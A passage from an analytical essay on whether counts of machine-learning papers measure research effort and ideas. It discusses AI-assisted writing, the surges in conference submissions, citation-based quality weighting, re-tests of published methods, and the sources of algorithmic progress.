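Other changes suggest that a paper now takes more work than it used to. The average paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, cited about 11 works in 1987 and 61 in 2022, as Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) report in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. The average number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024.

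Longer reference lists are weak evidence that papers contain more research. The number of papers NeurIPS accepted each year grew about 50-fold, so authors have more to cite. Cunningham and colleagues found longer abstracts and more references across science, but they also found more hype, so longer papers don't necessarily contain more research.

The experiments are probably a better guide. Karl and colleagues observe that many improvements on standard benchmarks are now tiny, and that in some contests the winner's gain was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Detecting a small gain reliably takes many more runs, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If the typical improvement falls from 1 percentage point to a quarter of a point, a team needs 16 times as many runs to be equally sure of it. Not every team runs the extra experiments, but when one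 does, the computing behind a paper can multiply while the labour hardly changes.

The number of AI papers per person has fallen only slightly since 2010–2012, so the labour that goes into each paper has probably grown by no more than about 10%.

### What AI assistance did to output per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known study of AI assistance, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word frequencies between the originals and the rewrites to detect AI assistance in later abstracts.

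Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as an "adopter" from the first paper that the detector flagged. They compared how many papers adopters posted before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted. Adoption was associated with a rise in papers posted of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 23.7% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This difference suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing, since people who write in a second language can save more time.

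If adopters on arXiv worked the same hours as before, a 36.2% rise in output means each paper took about 27% less time. If all of that time was saved on writing, each paper still contains as much research, so the count remains a fair measure of ideas but overstates the growth of effort. The size of the overstatement in annual growth depends on the length of the series. If a whole field made this switch over three years, the switch would add about 10 percentage points a year to the growth of its paper count in those years, but only 2.4 points a year when averaged over 13 years.

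It is unclear how far these estimates apply to machine learning, because Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI fields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results. They also don't claim that the tools caused the rise. Someone who happens to be writing a lot of papers gives the detector more chances to flag one, which would make the effect look too large. But the detector misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so some users were probably in the comparison group, which would make the effect look too small.

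Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of each preprint's writing by the length of its sentences and words. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so this result does cover machine learning. Polished, complex writing used to be a weak sign that the authors had taken care over the work. Now that it takes almost no effort, reviewers have one less way to spot weak papers before they are counted.

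### AI-written text in machine learning papers

Later studies cover AI research directly. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text and applied it to sections of 1.3 million arXiv papers. They set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of text from before 2023. It flagged 4.1% in 2023 and 25.4% in the first seven months of 2026.

Most of the flagged text looked like human writing that AI had polished or paraphrased, and the detector classed less than 2% of it as written from scratch by AI. Style changed most in conclusions, discussions and summaries of related work, and less in methods and results. This is consistent with AI mainly saving writing time. But such a detector only examines prose, so it would miss a paper written entirely by people after an AI agent had run all the experiments.

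Peer review seems to filter out some of the weaker AI-assisted work. Li, Wan and colleagues found that ICLR papers with the most AI-like abstracts received lower ratings, though acceptance rates dropped only for the top tenth by AI-likeness. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) used a different detector and found that AI-detection scores at NeurIPS and ICLR had risen for all submissions, but faster for those the conferences did not accept. A count of accepted papers should therefore be more reliable than a count of submissions or preprints.

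A few submissions contain no finished research. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and more than a dozen arXiv papers with blanks where results should be, or with notes describing results as placeholders. One arXiv abstract reports a success rate of 100%, but the caption of the table it comes from reads "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers. Twenty is a tiny number for a conference of ICLR's size, but the search could only find papers that still contained the blanks or notes.

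### The jump in submissions for 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665.

The number of researchers can't have doubled in a year, since it takes several years to train one. If their number grew by 10%, the average researcher submitted about 1.9 times as many papers as the year before. The increase came despite new rules meant to restrain it. STOC limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public under the authors' names, and required a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

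Submissions to two rival conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%, so authors didn't simply switch from those conferences either. Resubmission may explain part of the increase, since authors can send a paper rejected by one conference to the next, but AI is probably the main cause. The STOC committee says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem.

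The committee also expects many more mediocre papers, but *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) reports that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theory conferences, is becoming more common. If such work accounts for much of the increase in STOC submissions, the number of submissions is still a passable measure of ideas but has become a poor measure of labour.

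Machine learning papers usually need experiments as well as arguments, and AI systems can run the experiments too. The automated pipeline that Lu and colleagues presented in *Nature* in March 2026 produced the workshop paper that Chan and colleagues cite as an early proof of concept.

Submissions to ICLR have grown even faster than those to STOC, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR's organisers complain that AI can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them. For 2027 they limited each author to 20 submissions, and each newcomer to one unless a co-author was a qualified reviewer.

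The ICLR organisers' figures for 2026 give some idea of what the extra papers are like. About a fifth of that year's submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The organisers said many of the papers without a qualified author were excellent and were accepted.

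## Can citations turn a paper count into a count of ideas?

A plain count gives the paper that introduced the Transformer the same weight as a paper nobody reads. A quality-weighted count weights each paper by how often later papers cite it. Machine-written filler and papers that each report a small piece of one study should then add almost nothing, and the total should come closer to the number of new ideas.

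### Quality weights for patents

The strongest precedent comes from the older dispute about patents, in which Griliches suspected that patents had fallen behind research spending because the average patent had come to represent more. Lanjouw and Schankerman (1999), in *The Quality of Ideas*, tested this idea on about 8,000 US patents from 1960 to 1991. They used four indicators of a patent's quality:

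- forward citations, the number of later patents that cite it;
- backward citations, the number of earlier patents it cites;
- claims, the separate statements of what it protects;
- family size, the number of countries in which the owner applied for protection.

Each indicator is noisy. For example, one lawyer may write more claims than another for the same invention. Lanjouw and Schankerman assumed that a patent's quality is what makes all four indicators rise and fall together, and combined the indicators into an index that gives more weight to the less noisy ones. Knowing all four removes about two-thirds of the uncertainty about a patent's quality, and forward citations help the most. The index also predicted decisions that weren't used to build it. Owners were more likely to renew patents with high scores, and those patents were more likely to end up in court.

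They then applied the index to about 100 American manufacturing firms in the 1980s. Research spending rose by more than 80% over the decade and the number of patents by only 30%, so patents per dollar fell by over a quarter. But the average quality of a patent also rose by more than 30%. Adjusted for quality, patent output therefore grew by about 70% (1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7), close to the growth in spending, so most of the apparent fall in research productivity disappears. In pharmaceuticals, where spending more than doubled without any increase in patents, the adjustment removed only part of the fall.

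Lanjouw and Schankerman still found a considerable decline in productivity when they weighted patents only by forward citations. When they corrected the citations for a general increase in citing, much of the growth in measured quality disappeared. They could not tell whether patents had improved or inventors had started to cite more.

*Research Productivity and Patent Quality* (Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2002), a larger study of over 100,000 patents, found that forward citations were the best indicator of patent quality only for drugs. In the other six fields, the number of claims was more informative. Adjusting for quality reduced the fall in patents per research dollar between 1980 and 1993 from 20% to 7% in chemicals and from 40% to 29% in mechanical engineering. In drugs, where the fall was about 50%, the adjustment made almost no difference by the end of the period.

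Unlike patents, papers have no claims, foreign filings or renewal fees, and no examiner checks whether they cite the right earlier work. An analyst of machine learning would therefore have to rely mostly on forward citations. These left a large decline unexplained in the first study and came second to claims in most fields in the other.

### Why a citation is not a stable unit

Every citation that one paper receives is an entry in another paper's reference list. If we ignore citations to and from other fields, the average is

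citations per paper = references per later paper × (number of later papers ÷ number of papers they can cite)

Both terms on the right can change without any change in the quality of research. NeurIPS reference lists grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, or 4.9% a year with continuous compounding. If the whole field followed the same pattern, total citations would have grown 4.9 percentage points a year faster than the number of papers, even if the average paper was no better. Rangarajan and Krishnan report that the average has since fallen, to 56.4 references in 2023 and 55.2 in 2024, and nobody has established why it fell. In a citation-weighted count, this fall would now appear as a decline in quality.

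The second term depends on how fast the field is growing. If papers cite only work from three years earlier and the field grows by 10% a year, there are 1.33 citing papers for each citable paper. At 30% a year there are 2.2, so the average paper gets about 65% more citations even though reference lists are the same length. Papers written just before a boom therefore look unusually important.

Lanjouw and Schankerman tried to work out how much of a rise in patent citations came from better patents and how much from a greater tendency to cite. They started from an estimate that a patent was 1.63 times as likely to be cited in 1985–93 as a comparable one in 1977–85, and attributed 16% of the increase to quality and 84% to the tendency to cite. It is hard to see how this split follows from their calculation. They also found that one citation from the earlier period indicated as much quality as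 1.10 from the later one, which would mean that citations lost only about 9% of their value and that most of the increase was due to quality. The correction is fragile even with four indicators and a very large sample.

### Four ways to weight the count

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in one year and 4,000 in a later year. Ten of the earlier papers and twenty of the later ones contain an important idea, so a good measure of important ideas should double.

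Reference lists also double in length, so a paper of any given rank gets twice as many citations. The average rises from 10 citations per paper to 20. In the early year, 4% of papers have at least 50 citations and 1% have at least 100.

| Measure | Early year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, unweighted | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4-fold |
| Total citations | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8-fold |
| Citations divided by the year's average | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4-fold |
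| Papers in the year's top 1% | 10 | 40 | 4-fold |
| Papers with at least 100 citations | 10 | 160 | 16-fold |
| Important ideas | 10 | 20 | 2-fold |

None of the measures grows at the right rate, and two do worse than the plain count. Total citations grow eightfold because there are more papers and their reference lists are longer.

Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its year corrects for citation inflation, but it also removes any real change in average quality. In a year when the average is 20, a paper with 60 citations counts as 3 and one with 10 counts as a half. These weights average 1 in every year, so they add up to the number of papers. The method is still a sensible way to compare laboratories within a single year, since a laboratory with a few influential papers can outrank one with many trivial ones.

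Counting only the most cited 1% of each year's papers fails in a similar way, because that count always grows exactly as fast as the total. If the number of papers per year rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the number counted as important rises from 10 to 40, whatever the papers contain.

A fixed threshold at least allows the share of important papers to change, but it gets easier to reach as reference lists get longer. A paper that would once have had 50 citations now has 100, so 4% of the later papers pass instead of 1%. Faster growth of the field would have the same effect, because more new papers could cite each earlier one.

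Citations also reflect more than the value of an idea. Rangarajan and Krishnan compared the most and least cited tenths of each year's NeurIPS papers and found that the most cited were easier to read, with sentences about 1.2 words shorter. The difference is small, and good researchers may also be better writers. But if AI tools change how papers are written, they could change who gets cited without changing the research.

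### Waiting for citations

A paper published last month has had almost no chance to be cited. Without a correction, the most recent years of any citation-weighted series will show a collapse in research output.

Counting only the citations from each paper's first five years gives old and new papers equal time to be cited. But at the end of 2026, such a series would have to stop with papers published in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and before AI agents did any research. A two-year window would extend the series to 2024, though it would reward papers that were briefly fashionable.

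It is unclear how much information a short window loses. In the first patent study, citations in the first five years had a correlation of 0.54 with citations in years six to ten, and 0.38 with those in years eleven to fifteen. Lanjouw and Schankerman found in that study that waiting longer than five years did not make citations a better indicator of quality, except possibly for drugs. In their larger study, however, doubling the window to ten years roughly doubled the share of the variation in citations that reflected quality. Machine learning papers probably attract citations sooner than patents do, but an idea that becomes useful only when computing gets cheaper could still take a decade to be recognised.

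### An anchor outside the citation record

An analyst can use citations to rank papers from the same year, but not to tell whether that year's papers were better or worse overall than an earlier year's. Comparing years requires a sign of value that comes from outside the citation record and keeps the same meaning over time.

For patents, one candidate is the stock market. Lanjouw and Schankerman found in the larger study that a drug company at the 75th percentile for average patent quality was worth 9.4% more than an otherwise similar company at the median. For mechanical engineering firms, the difference was 1.3%. But year-to-year changes in the quality of one company's patents had almost no connection with its market value, and growth estimates depend on such changes.

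Different anchors can also give opposite answers. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied American firms' patents from 1977 onwards. They counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. But the average patent's stock market value has fallen, as measured by how much a firm's share price moves when it receives a patent. According to the article, this is because firms are still good at inventing but have become worse at profiting from their inventions. If so, market value is a poor anchor for ideas, because it also depends on competition and how quickly customers adopt new products.

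In machine learning, the best anchor may be use in deployed models. An analyst could list the techniques in each year's leading models and trace each one to the paper that introduced it. If one year's leading models used 20 techniques from the previous five years, and a later year's used 30, the supply of useful ideas would have grown by half, however many papers the field had published. This count would exclude widely cited methods that no developer used.

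Such a list would have gaps, because companies often keep the details of their best models secret. It would also need weights, since one technique may halve the computing a model needs and another may save 1%. The analyst could weight each technique by the computing it saves, but the combined savings would be close to the growth of software efficiency, which the paper count was supposed to approximate. The list would still show how much of that growth came from published research.

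### Do important results grow more slowly than papers?

In the hypothetical field above, papers quadrupled while important ideas only doubled. Some scholars consider this pattern normal. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that the number of important results grows only as a power, below 1, of the number of all results:

important results = c × (all results)^γ

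Here c is a constant and γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, important results grow with the square root of the total. A field that grows from 10,000 results to a million would then have 100 times as many results but only 10 times as many important ones.

Rescher (2009), in *Quality Retardation*, adds that the higher the standard, the more slowly the number of results meeting it grows. Significant results might have an exponent γ of 0.75, and very important ones 0.25. For first-rate results, Rescher used a logarithm instead of a power, so each tenfold increase in the total adds the same number of them. A field whose total output grew exponentially would then make first-rate discoveries at a constant rate.

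With continuous compounding, the growth rate of important results is γ times the growth rate of all results. If all AI results grew as fast as AI papers on arXiv, at 28.8% a year, important results grew by 14.4% a year with a γ of 0.5, and by 7.2% with a γ of 0.25. Anyone who used paper counts to measure output would have to multiply the growth rate of papers by γ.

In earlier work on the growth of physics, Price instead gave every paper the same weight, arguing that this was safe as long as the distribution of merit among papers stayed about the same. This amounts to assuming that γ is 1, and a plain paper count still depends on that assumption.

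Citations can't settle which value of γ is right, because defining important papers as the most-cited 1% automatically makes γ equal to 1. A list of prizewinning papers has the opposite problem, because a conference that gives ten awards every year will appear to produce important work at a constant rate however much it grows.

It is also unclear why γ would be below 1. Important discoveries may really become rarer as a field expands, or readers may only have time to recognise a limited number of papers as important. If readers' time is the limit, the extra ideas exist and could still be used in a deployed model, even though few people cite them. Without an independent measure of importance, the power law is a plausible guess about output, but nobody can yet use it to correct a paper count.

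### Adjusting researchers for quality

Using publications to measure research input raises a similar problem, because a count of authors gives a leading scientist and a first-year student the same weight. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this has distorted the evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers must have been less able on average.

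Ekerdt and Wu found that researchers who left for other jobs had earned less than those who stayed. People who switch between research and other work are probably close to the margin, meaning that a small change in pay or conditions could lead them to enter or leave research. The earnings gap therefore suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. From this gap and the growing spread of researchers' earnings, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. They attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of college education, which greatly widened the pool of potential researchers.

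A headcount therefore overstates the growth of effort, by about 1.2 percentage points a year over this period. In a later abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that research productivity has fallen only half as much as earlier studies found. For example, if output per researcher fell to an eighth of its old level, output per unit of ability fell to a quarter. They expect the effect to end when the research share of the workforce stops growing. Accounting for it makes long-run economic growth 1.85 times as fast in the models they consider.

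In machine learning, the same effect could be much larger. The number of authors in arXiv's AI categories grew about 46-fold in 13 years. If average ability halved each time that number tripled, total effort would have grown only about fourfold, or by 11% a year instead of 29.5%.

But this calculation is almost certainly too pessimistic. Many of the new arXiv authors were already experienced researchers, and high salaries attracted very able people. We can't tell from the American data whether average ability fell, or by how much.

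Citations can help if the comparison stays within one year, because inflation then affects everyone equally. In the 2026 appendix to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu compared groups of American inventors by the decade of their first patent. They counted the citations each patent received in the ten years after it was granted, and adjusted for the year of the grant. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations a year than those who started in the 1980s. The gap hardly changed when they also adjusted for technology and the number of co-inventors.

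However, in any given year the later group is also less experienced. Ekerdt and Wu limited the problem by using only the first ten years of each career, but they acknowledge that inexperience could still explain part of the gap. New inventors may also need longer to become productive now that there is more to learn.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the quality of machine learning researchers directly. They gathered 49,251 papers, mostly from arXiv, and matched each paper's authors to their earlier publications, citations, grant funding and institutions' rankings. They then trained a neural network to reduce this information to a single number for each paper, which they call human capital. The network used that number to predict the paper's citations and the prestige of the journal or conference that would publish it.

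On papers the network had not seen in training, the scores explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as an author's previous citations. Most other measures were nearly useless for teams with hardly any previous publications, but the scores worked for them too, which is an advantage in a field with so many newcomers.

Besiroglu and colleagues used the scores to study progress in computer vision. Across 136 image classification and object detection models, a team with 1% more human capital made progress about 0.3% faster, after allowing for its computing power. This suggests the scores measure something that matters for research, not only for getting cited.

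These scores are less suitable for measuring how fast a field's total research effort grows. The network learned to predict citations and prestige, so its scores have the weaknesses of both measures. Authors' citation records also tend to look better in later years because everyone cites more, which could make researchers appear to improve over time. As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, human capital has no natural unit. A team that scores 4 doesn't necessarily do twice as much research as a team that scores 2, so adding up the scores of every team in a field would not give its total research effort.

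## Do more papers go with more capable systems?

The number of AI papers and the capability of AI systems have both risen for decades, so in a weak sense they go together. It is harder to show that the research behind the papers explains the rise in capability. If it does, capability should rise faster when the field does more research than its trend predicts, and more slowly when the field does less.

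A correlation between paper counts and AI capabilities can't show that the two are related, because any two quantities that grow steadily are strongly correlated. Suppose AI papers grow by 25% a year and bicycle sales in some city grow by 5%. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so the correlation between their logarithms is exactly 1.

Papers and capability are connected in several ways. Companies that raise money for larger training runs also use it to hire more researchers, so spending may drive both. Impressive systems attract people to the field, so some papers result from capability.

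Comparing growth rates doesn't establish cause either. The benchmark index of Douglas and Verstyuk doubles three or four times for every doubling of papers, but almost any causal explanation could fit that ratio. Besiroglu found that the number of authors in computer vision grew tenfold without speeding up progress. That result is equally consistent with research mattering while discoveries get harder, and with λ and β both being zero, so that the rate of progress doesn't depend on how many people work on it.

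### Testing whether research input matters

Erdil and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, the data for any measure of research input should rule out a λ of zero. If λ is zero, I^λ equals 1 whatever I is, so the idea production function no longer depends on research input.

To apply the standard, they fit the equation twice, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero. The free version always fits at least as well, since λ can be zero there too. A likelihood ratio test then gives a p-value, which is roughly how often an improvement in fit at least this large would occur by chance if research input had no effect.

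They ran the test on American productivity, using the data of Bloom and colleagues, and on the chess program Stockfish.

| | US productivity, 1948–2014 | Stockfish, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Research spending divided by wages | Tests per day |
| Observations of output | 66 | 255 |
| Best estimate of λ | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| Standard error of λ | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| p-value for λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
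| Best estimate of r | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The American estimate of λ looks large, but its standard error is also large. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 simulated data sets, six of the resulting estimates were negative, which would mean that more research slows progress.

The test is weak here because the input and output series have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces n observations to n × (1 − ρ²) useful ones, which leaves only about three out of 67. A p-value of 0.13 is therefore poor evidence that research matters, but it isn't evidence that research doesn't matter, because a test with so few useful observations would probably miss a real effect.

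For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues converted the program's chess rating into software efficiency, counting a gain of about 100 rating points as a doubling. The number of tests followed efficiency much less closely than in the American data, so the statistical test could distinguish the two. A λ of 0.39 means doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions of the model to the first 80% of the Stockfish data and compared how well each predicted the rest. The version with a free λ gave the later data a likelihood about 16 times as high as the other version did, which they call only a slight advantage.

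The Stockfish result may still not be causal. If developers run more tests when they have promising ideas, tests and progress will rise together, even if extra tests alone would achieve little. Ruling this out would require a case where the number of tests changed for an unrelated reason, such as a sudden donation of computers. Erdil and colleagues looked for a suitable case and didn't find one.

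### Why paper counts rarely get this far

The studies that use publications as an input to AI research can't run this test, because they usually have only an average growth rate for output. With the right θ, a model in which research has no effect can match any single growth rate exactly. Erdil and colleagues reported intervals for λ in computer vision and three other fields that all lie above zero, but their method allowed only positive values, so the intervals don't show that research matters.

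A proper test would need yearly figures for software efficiency that distinguish fast years from slow ones, and nobody has reliable ones for language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports estimates of the average rate of improvement ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. One of the main estimates also assumes that software improves exponentially with time, so it cannot show whether some years were faster than others.

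Even good yearly figures might not be enough. If papers and efficiency had a correlation of 0.99 over 13 years, those years would provide about a quarter of one useful observation by the rule of thumb. Fields where research effort has jumped or collapsed would be much more informative than fields where it has grown smoothly.

### Re-tests of published methods

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and reports that it beats earlier ones. If these gains were real and could be combined, most papers would make systems at least slightly more capable. Several groups have tested these claims by running many published methods under the same conditions.

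An early example is *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020). Metric learning trains a network to judge how similar two images are. Papers from the previous four years had reported great advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned each method's settings with equal care, most performed about equally well.

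Much of the reported progress in metric learning had come from changes other than the proposed methods. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than its competitors did, and that network was 7.6 percentage points more accurate on a standard set of images before any metric learning. In most papers, researchers also chose settings by checking results on the test data, which makes a method look better than it would on new images.

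In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in one code base. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes, methods first developed in that code base, or designs that used more parameters (the numbers a network learns) or ran more slowly.

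To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the researchers who developed 12 methods. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version of their method was correct. The comparison was still somewhat harsh, because it mostly used the same training settings for every method, and some may need their own.

Newer methods have not done much better. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 later modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters. (Their total of 20 includes the unmodified model.) They measured average accuracy on 12 standard tests, and trained the unmodified model three times to see how much the score varied by chance.

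Six modifications scored significantly higher than the unmodified model, six scored significantly lower, and seven did not differ significantly. With 19 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. After correcting for this, two improvements and five declines remained significant. The modification with the larger improvement raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%, and the other failed to train properly in a 3-billion-parameter model.

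Even the surviving improvement is uncertain, because three runs give only a rough idea of chance variation. A stricter comparison, based on three runs of each model, gives it a p-value of 0.0053, or 0.10 after the same correction. But Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each method. They also picked the modifications to cover a range of types, so we can't assume the same share of all published methods would fail.

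### Optimisers and weak baselines

The clearest explanation of why gains disappear comes from work on optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training. Most language model developers have used an optimiser called AdamW, and many papers propose alternatives that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives and searched for the best settings for each. No alternative trained models more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the largest speedup fell from that figure at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the faster optimisers no longer improved scores on standard tests.

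Many of the original papers compared their method with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. One paper, which had tuned AdamW separately, reported a speed-up of 1.4 times, and Wen and colleagues note that this claim was the closest to what they measured.

Their own rankings are not final either. Another group that benchmarked optimisers at around the same time got a different order, apparently in part because it processed less data at each training step. A method can therefore be useful in one setting and useless in another, and a single re-test may miss that.

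Counting optimiser papers as output would greatly exaggerate progress. Wen and colleagues list ten published claims of faster training, eight of them twofold, one 1.4-fold and one threefold. If all ten were true and could be combined, training would be more than 1,000 times as fast. But a developer who adopts one of these optimisers has to give up most of the others.

### Two changes account for most of the measured gains

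If most published methods add little, a few must account for most of the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate by Ho and others that language models needed 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with and without various improvements, and compared them with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave only 7.9, so the gains from different improvements can overlap.

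However, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. At a higher level of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computing as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. They added the benefit of a corrected rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more training data, and this benefit also grows with scale. The doublings in the table are calculated from their figures.

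| Change | Reduction in computing | Doublings of efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Corrected rule for model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

By this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the explained progress. A single 2017 paper introduced the Transformer, and a single 2022 paper introduced the corrected rule, though both papers built on earlier research.

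The total is very uncertain. It is 485-fold if the difference in scaling between the two designs is 25% smaller, and about 36,000-fold if that difference is 25% larger. Other ways of varying the trend give an even wider range. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations. The estimate for 2023 assumes a training run of about 10^22, so it extends the trend by a factor of roughly 100,000. The finding that two changes dominate is more reliable than the total, because it held in all these variations.

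### Progress without new papers

If the value of an innovation grows with computing, measured progress can continue even when researchers discover nothing new. Suppose developers already know how to build a Transformer and train larger ones each year. The gap in computing between their models and equally good LSTMs widens, so efficiency measured against the LSTM keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it would rise by about 63% a year. Efficiency measured against a standard Transformer would stay the same.

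Growth in computing weakens the case that papers explain capability. Computing for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and some of the measured improvement in software may be a delayed effect of one old paper combined with more chips. A regression of efficiency on paper counts would attribute that improvement to papers published in the meantime.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different reading of the same finding. It suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large-scale training because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might have worked on other methods and found some that help small models. If so, the concentration of gains reflects what researchers were looking for more than how much they could have found.

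Better training data may matter more than either explanation allows. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of seven public model designs and seven public data sets from 2019 to 2025. They report that better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest data and design reduced it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

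Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant, because much of it made larger training runs possible without making small ones cheaper. The result may also differ for big models, which can tolerate poorer data. But Epoch AI also thinks data probably accounts for much of the progress, partly because capabilities kept improving during a year when training runs grew little. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and presumably little of that work is published in papers.

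### Failed attempts as the price of success

The re-tests are strong evidence against using paper counts to measure output, but much weaker evidence against using them to measure effort. If nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, a field may have to try many to find a few that do.

Suppose one idea in 50 works. A field that tries 1,000 ideas a year finds 20 that work, and if it doubles its effort, it finds 40. Now suppose discoveries get harder and only one idea in 100 works, so the field has to try 2,000 to find 20. This lower success rate is the diminishing returns that β describes. If each attempt becomes a paper, the paper count doubles, which is correct as a measure of effort but wrong as a measure of output, because the field still finds only 20 ideas that work.

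Evidence from Stockfish gives this argument some support. Every test counts as input, whether or not the change makes the program stronger, and the number of tests did help to explain progress. Papers are a less complete record of attempts because researchers rarely publish their failures. Most of the methods that failed in the re-tests had been published as successes.

The history of the Transformer also fits. The modern Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues used includes two of the small changes that helped in the 2021 re-test: a new activation function and a simpler way of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range. Researchers may also need to pursue many ideas at once, because an innovation that matters at large scale can have only a modest effect in a small experiment.

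Some failed attempts are waste, though, such as repeats of other groups' unpublished failures. Karl and colleagues also argue that the pressure to publish leads researchers to choose projects that are unlikely to fail. That weakens the claim that success requires failures, because if researchers mostly make safe changes to existing methods, their papers may not be part of a search for the next Transformer.

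The optimiser results include both avoidable failure and failure that is a normal part of research. Claimed twofold speed-ups fell to 1.4-fold or less once AdamW had good settings, which the original researchers could have discovered with a fairer comparison. The further drop to 1.1-fold appeared only in larger models, so someone had to train those models to find it.

### How to tell search from waste

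A better study would re-test a random sample of methods from each year's papers under equal conditions, first in small models and then in large ones. Methods that fail in small models because the original comparison was unfair would be evidence of waste, while those that fail only in large models would be evidence of search. Existing re-tests can't show whether the balance between waste and search has changed, because researchers chose the methods by hand and used different standards of success.

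Before such a re-test, researchers could also predict which methods will hold up. If experts can pick out most of the failures from a description, the field could have avoided much of the work, but if they do no better than chance, the attempts were probably necessary. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed, so failures are partly predictable, even if the people who worked on them couldn't have known.

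Company records could provide more direct evidence. For each improvement in a deployed model, a company could trace the experiments that led to it and note which failures changed what its researchers tried next. A failure was useful if it ruled out an option rather than repeating a known result.

Changes in the share of papers that are wasted effort affect estimates of r more than the size of that share does. If the share rises from one-third to two-thirds over a decade, useful effort grows about 7 percentage points a year more slowly than the paper count, with continuous compounding.

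## How the choice changes estimates of diminishing returns

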